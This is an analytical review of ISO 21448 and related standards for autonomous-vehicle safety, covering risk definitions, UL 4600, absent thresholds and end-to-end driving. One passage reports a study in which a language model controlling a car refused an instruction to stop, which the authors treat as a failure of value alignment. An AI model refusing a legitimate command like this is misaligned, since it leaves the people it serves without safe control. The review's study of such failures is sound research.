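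Burton had already outlined such a cycle in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples. The approach gives engineers a reason for choosing one test over another. Its weakness is that experts have to draw the causal model, and if they leave out a cause, such as a labelling tool that handles dusk images badly, they may not look for evidence of it.

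In its defence, ISO 21448 already describes an iterative process, which Clause 13 continues after release. ISO/PAS 8800 has since added guidance on the learned component. The criticism therefore applies less to the order of the activities than to the evidence that should connect them. Without that evidence, a team can repeat the process several times and still not know whether a better detection score has made the car safer.

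### Is the absence of unreasonable risk enough?

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that the absence of unreasonable risk is too narrow a definition of safety for driverless cars. Besides avoiding collisions, human drivers deal with events nobody planned for, decide when the weather is too bad to continue, make way for emergency vehicles and take responsibility for obeying the law, and a driverless car has to do all of this itself.

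By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency responders. A robotaxi that stops because it cannot handle a situation reduces its own risk of a crash, but it may block a fire engine. Nobody showed conclusively that any of these cases injured anyone.

A developer could apply ISO 21448 here by treating the blocking of an ambulance as hazardous behaviour, since a delay can harm the patient. Koopman and Widen anticipate this reply and argue that a standard should state the wider meaning explicitly, because companies have a strong incentive to interpret definitions in whatever way makes compliance cheapest.

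Koopman and Widen also doubt that a developer can find enough of the hazards before release. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of dangerous event, each of which a car meets once every 100 million km. Together, these events occur once every 10,000 km. A test fleet that drives 3 million km will meet about 300 of them, nearly all of different kinds. If the engineers fix every one, the overall rate falls by only 3 percent. ISO 21448 allows for improvement after release but, according to Koopman and Widen, assumes that the risk is already reasonable at release. With so many rare hazards, a developer may expect the risk to be reasonable and still be very uncertain.

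*Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) equates the absence of unreasonable risk with a car that is not dangerous enough for a recall. Koopman compares this to food that is merely not poisonous, a lower bar than being edible. The comparison fits how NHTSA uses "unreasonable risk" when it looks for defects. It is less fair to ISO's definition, which refers to society's moral standards and so can be read more strictly.

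### Who bears the risk

Average risk can fall while one group becomes worse off. Koopman and Widen imagine a system that halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If 100 people used to die each year, 15 of them pedestrians, 50 would now die, including 30 pedestrians. The system would have a positive risk balance, but it would have shifted much of the remaining risk from people in cars to pedestrians, who never chose to use it.

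Eleven of the 74 incidents in San Francisco happened in or around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The Tenderloin is also one of the busiest areas for emergency services, so this count does not establish that the companies exposed its residents to more risk than residents of other districts. A fair comparison would need the number of robotaxi miles and emergency calls in each district.

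Clause 7 of ISO 21448 offers some protection against unequal risk, but it applies to one scenario at a time. It does not require a team to add up the risks to pedestrians across scenarios and compare the total with their risk from human drivers.

Patel, Jung and Khatun describe the quantitative risk norm, which assigns an acceptable frequency to each class of severity. A team could adapt it to set its own separate limits for pedestrians, cyclists and car occupants. Someone would still have to decide how to divide the acceptable harm among these groups, which the review lists as an ethical difficulty. Separate limits also need more data, since even the IIHS study of Waymo's cars included too few pedestrian crashes for a firm comparison with human drivers.

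Koopman and Widen would define safety as meeting a set of constraints, only one of which is an acceptable average risk. Koopman (2024) lists others, including a fair distribution of risk, non-negligent driving and compliance with legal restrictions. Under this definition, a car that rolls through stop signs is not acceptably safe, even if doing so prevents some rear-end collisions.

The main difficulty is deciding where the constraints end. Koopman and Widen count it as a safety problem if robotaxis draw passengers from buses and trains, which are safer than cars. This could increase deaths, but a team designing a pedestrian detector cannot prevent it. The proposal is more convincing for behaviour that the developer controls. California banned Waymo from driving on freeways after its cars entered construction zones without hurting anyone, which shows that a regulator may already judge safety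 this way.

### UL 4600 and prompts for omissions

Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that takes a different approach from ISO 21448. UL 4600 requires a safety case and supplies long lists of prompts, which are topics the developer should consider when writing the case. The prompts are meant to expose omissions, especially of unusual conditions where the vehicle will drive.

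| | ISO 21448 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Levels 1 to 5 and emergency intervention systems | Levels 3 to 5 |
| Main requirement | Activities and the documents they produce | A safety case with claims and evidence |
| Harm that counts | Injury to people | Also damage to property, animals and the environment |
| Risk of the whole vehicle | Acceptance criteria for the residual risk | Adding up all risks is highly recommended |
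| Gaps found after release | Field monitoring | Field feedback and safety performance indicators |
| Who sets the acceptable level | The developer | The developer, in the safety case |

A safety performance indicator is a measurement that tests whether part of the safety case still holds, such as a count of how often cars enter closed lanes.

UL 4600 is no more specific than ISO 21448 about how to test perception. Hoss and colleagues examined an early version, which required developers to report at least the rates of false negatives and false positives. Those rates alone would not distinguish a detector that misses distant parked cars from one that misses children in the lane. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says UL 4600 explicitly does not prescribe a design process or safety methodology.

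Prompts can remind a team of known issues it has forgotten, but they cannot list a hazard that nobody has thought of, and a team can answer them superficially. Developers can also combine the two approaches. In 2020, a working group of MISRA, a UK-based automotive software body, published a structured argument for SOTIF, and MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) continues that work for Levels 4 and 5. The case for UL 4600 is based on comparing the texts of the standards, so it does not show whether companies that follow UL 4600 have fewer crashes.

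### A process without thresholds

Betschinske and colleagues count nine normative clauses in ISO 21448, all of which describe activities. None sets a maximum crash rate or a minimum detection rate. Critics can therefore object that two companies may both comply while selling products that differ greatly in safety.

Suppose two companies develop the same emergency braking system for a country where human drivers have one rear-end collision per million kilometres. Company A accepts one false braking per million kilometres and tests at 63 percent confidence, so it needs 1.0 million km without a false braking. Company B applies a safety factor of ten and tests at 99 percent confidence, so it needs 46 million km. Both can carry out every activity in the standard and document it well, but A accepts ten times as many false brakings as B. A system exactly at its company's limit has a 37 percent chance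 of passing the test at A and a 1 percent chance at B.

Differences can also arise by accident. One engineer told Saeeda and Abraham that as tools and methods change, "the risk analysis will give different scores". The 2025 review found a lack of common evaluation criteria, which makes such differences harder to notice.

Defenders of the standard can reply that no single number would suit every market and function. The death rate per mile in New Mexico is more than three times that in Rhode Island, so a limit based on one state would be too lenient or too strict in the other. False braking is more dangerous for a truck on a busy highway than for a slow shuttle on a private road. One method in the 2025 review uses characteristics of the target market to set acceptance criteria for a highway assistant. A manager at a supplier told Saeeda and Abraham that consumer testing based on Euro NCAP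 is also being adapted country by country.

This is a good argument against a universal crash rate, but it does not explain why the standard sets no minimum confidence level, which need not depend on the market. It also does not rule out fixed limits for narrowly defined functions. UN Regulation 171, for example, specifies how many seconds the driver of a Level 2 car may look away before the car must give a warning.

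Requiring companies to publish their acceptance criterion, confidence level and reasons for both would address part of the problem without a universal threshold. A regulator or buyer could then see when two companies had set different standards. Outsiders often cannot make this comparison now. For instance, Waymo's announcement of its safety case audit gave no thresholds.

### Sense, plan and act in end-to-end driving

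Part of Clause 4 covers the division of driving into sensing, planning and acting, which developers still find useful. PlusAI (2026), which develops automated trucks, gives the example of a truck that brakes for a plastic bag while a car follows closely behind. The company separates the flaw (a perception module that cannot reliably tell whether windblown debris is dangerous) from the trigger (a bag crossing the lane) and the situation (the car behind), so the perception team knows what to improve.

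Salay and colleagues had recommended confining machine learning to individual components, which would have preserved this division. Much of the industry has instead moved toward end-to-end learning. In the undated article *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Yoshida writes that Tesla made the switch several years ago and asks whether Waymo is doing the same.

*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of end-to-end driving system. In a monolithic system, a single network turns sensor data into driving commands. A modular system keeps separate parts for tasks such as perception and planning, connected by explicit interfaces but trained together.

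The division still works reasonably well for the modular design, because engineers can inspect what passes between the parts. Joint training complicates the diagnosis because the planner may learn to compensate for a recurring error in perception, so correcting that error could make the driving worse. A monolithic network may have no step that identifies the bag as an obstacle. Engineers can observe the bag and the braking, but cannot easily tell whether the network misperceived the bag or responded to it wrongly.

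Kou and colleagues adapted STPA, the method that works backwards from unsafe commands, to modular end-to-end driving. They applied it to each part of the network and to five stages of its life cycle, from gathering information to deployment. This let them treat an incomplete set of training scenes for a Level 3 highway system as an unsafe action by the developers, which an analysis of the finished car could miss. The extension is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. The same team designed the method, applied it and rated it above the alternatives, and they published only some of the unsafe actions they found.

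*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes a similar view of modular safety arguments in general. It predicts that the current approach will reach its limits in fully autonomous vehicles but can serve as a basis for extensions. It suggests a design that combines end-to-end learning with modules that engineers can still interpret and debug.

Some newer systems also take instructions in ordinary language. If a passenger tells such a car to reverse while someone is standing behind it, obeying is dangerous even if the car's perception is perfect. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) examines dangerous instructions in nine situations, such as overtaking and changing lanes. It studies SimLingo, a simulated car whose network combines camera images, language and driving actions, and builds safety arguments that require the car both to reject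 dangerous instructions and to carry out safe ones.

ISO 21448's causal model can describe this case. The instruction is a triggering condition, possibly through direct misuse, and the car's failure to reject it is a functional insufficiency. The model does not require assigning that insufficiency to sensing or planning.

General-purpose language models raise a further problem because the carmaker did not train them and may know little about their training data. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models in Talk2Drive, an open-source program that turns spoken requests into vehicle commands. Each model received 30 requests, ten each for highway, intersection and parking scenarios. One model refused an instruction to stop. Some answers arrived in less than 0.1 seconds, but some of the more capable models took many seconds, and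 a car at 50 km/h travels 42 m in three seconds.

The delay is a familiar performance insufficiency under ISO 21448, and faster models may solve it without solving the refusals. Feakins and colleagues treat the refusal as a failure of value alignment, meaning that the system's behaviour does not match human values and intent. ISO/PAS 8800 covers value alignment only briefly. They conclude that the available solutions under both standards are incomplete for language models that control vehicles. Their experiment shows that these failures can happen, but they do not claim to have measured how often drivers would encounter them.

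ISO 21448's definitions fit end-to-end driving better than its methods do. The terms "triggering condition", "insufficiency" and "hazardous behaviour" still make sense for a single large network. However, developers may not be able to test sensing and planning separately under Clause 10, and would then depend more on tests of the whole car. When a harm is rare, those tests cannot feasibly cover enough distance to prove that the car is safe.

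### The limits of expert judgement

An expert can show that a standard has a gap by argument alone, which is valuable because nobody has to be hurt in a crash first. Anyone can read the definition of harm and confirm that it leaves out property damage, and one plausible case of a robotaxi blocking a fire engine is enough to show that avoiding collisions is not all that matters.

Whether a particular safety case is convincing is harder to judge. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), based on 19 interviews, notes that few researchers have studied these cases empirically, partly because companies rarely share complete ones. Earlier studies it reviews found that practitioners consider assessing their confidence in a case important but difficult. Many outside critics therefore assess the text of a standard without seeing how companies apply it.

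Recording the objections to an expert judgement can make it more reliable. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) uses Assurance 2.0, a method in which engineers add "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, and try to resolve each one. The goal is a judgement that no credible new information would overturn. This is hard to achieve for a learned system that changes with every update, and engineers can resolve only the doubts that someone has raised.

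Expert opinion is also not enough to estimate the size of an effect. Koopman may be right that a wider definition would make driverless cars safer, and Burton may be right that causal models would improve the evidence, but we cannot work out from their arguments how many injuries either change would prevent. Some of the disagreements could be tested directly. For example, researchers could examine the missing thresholds by asking several independent teams to apply ISO 21448 to the same braking system and comparing the risks they accept.
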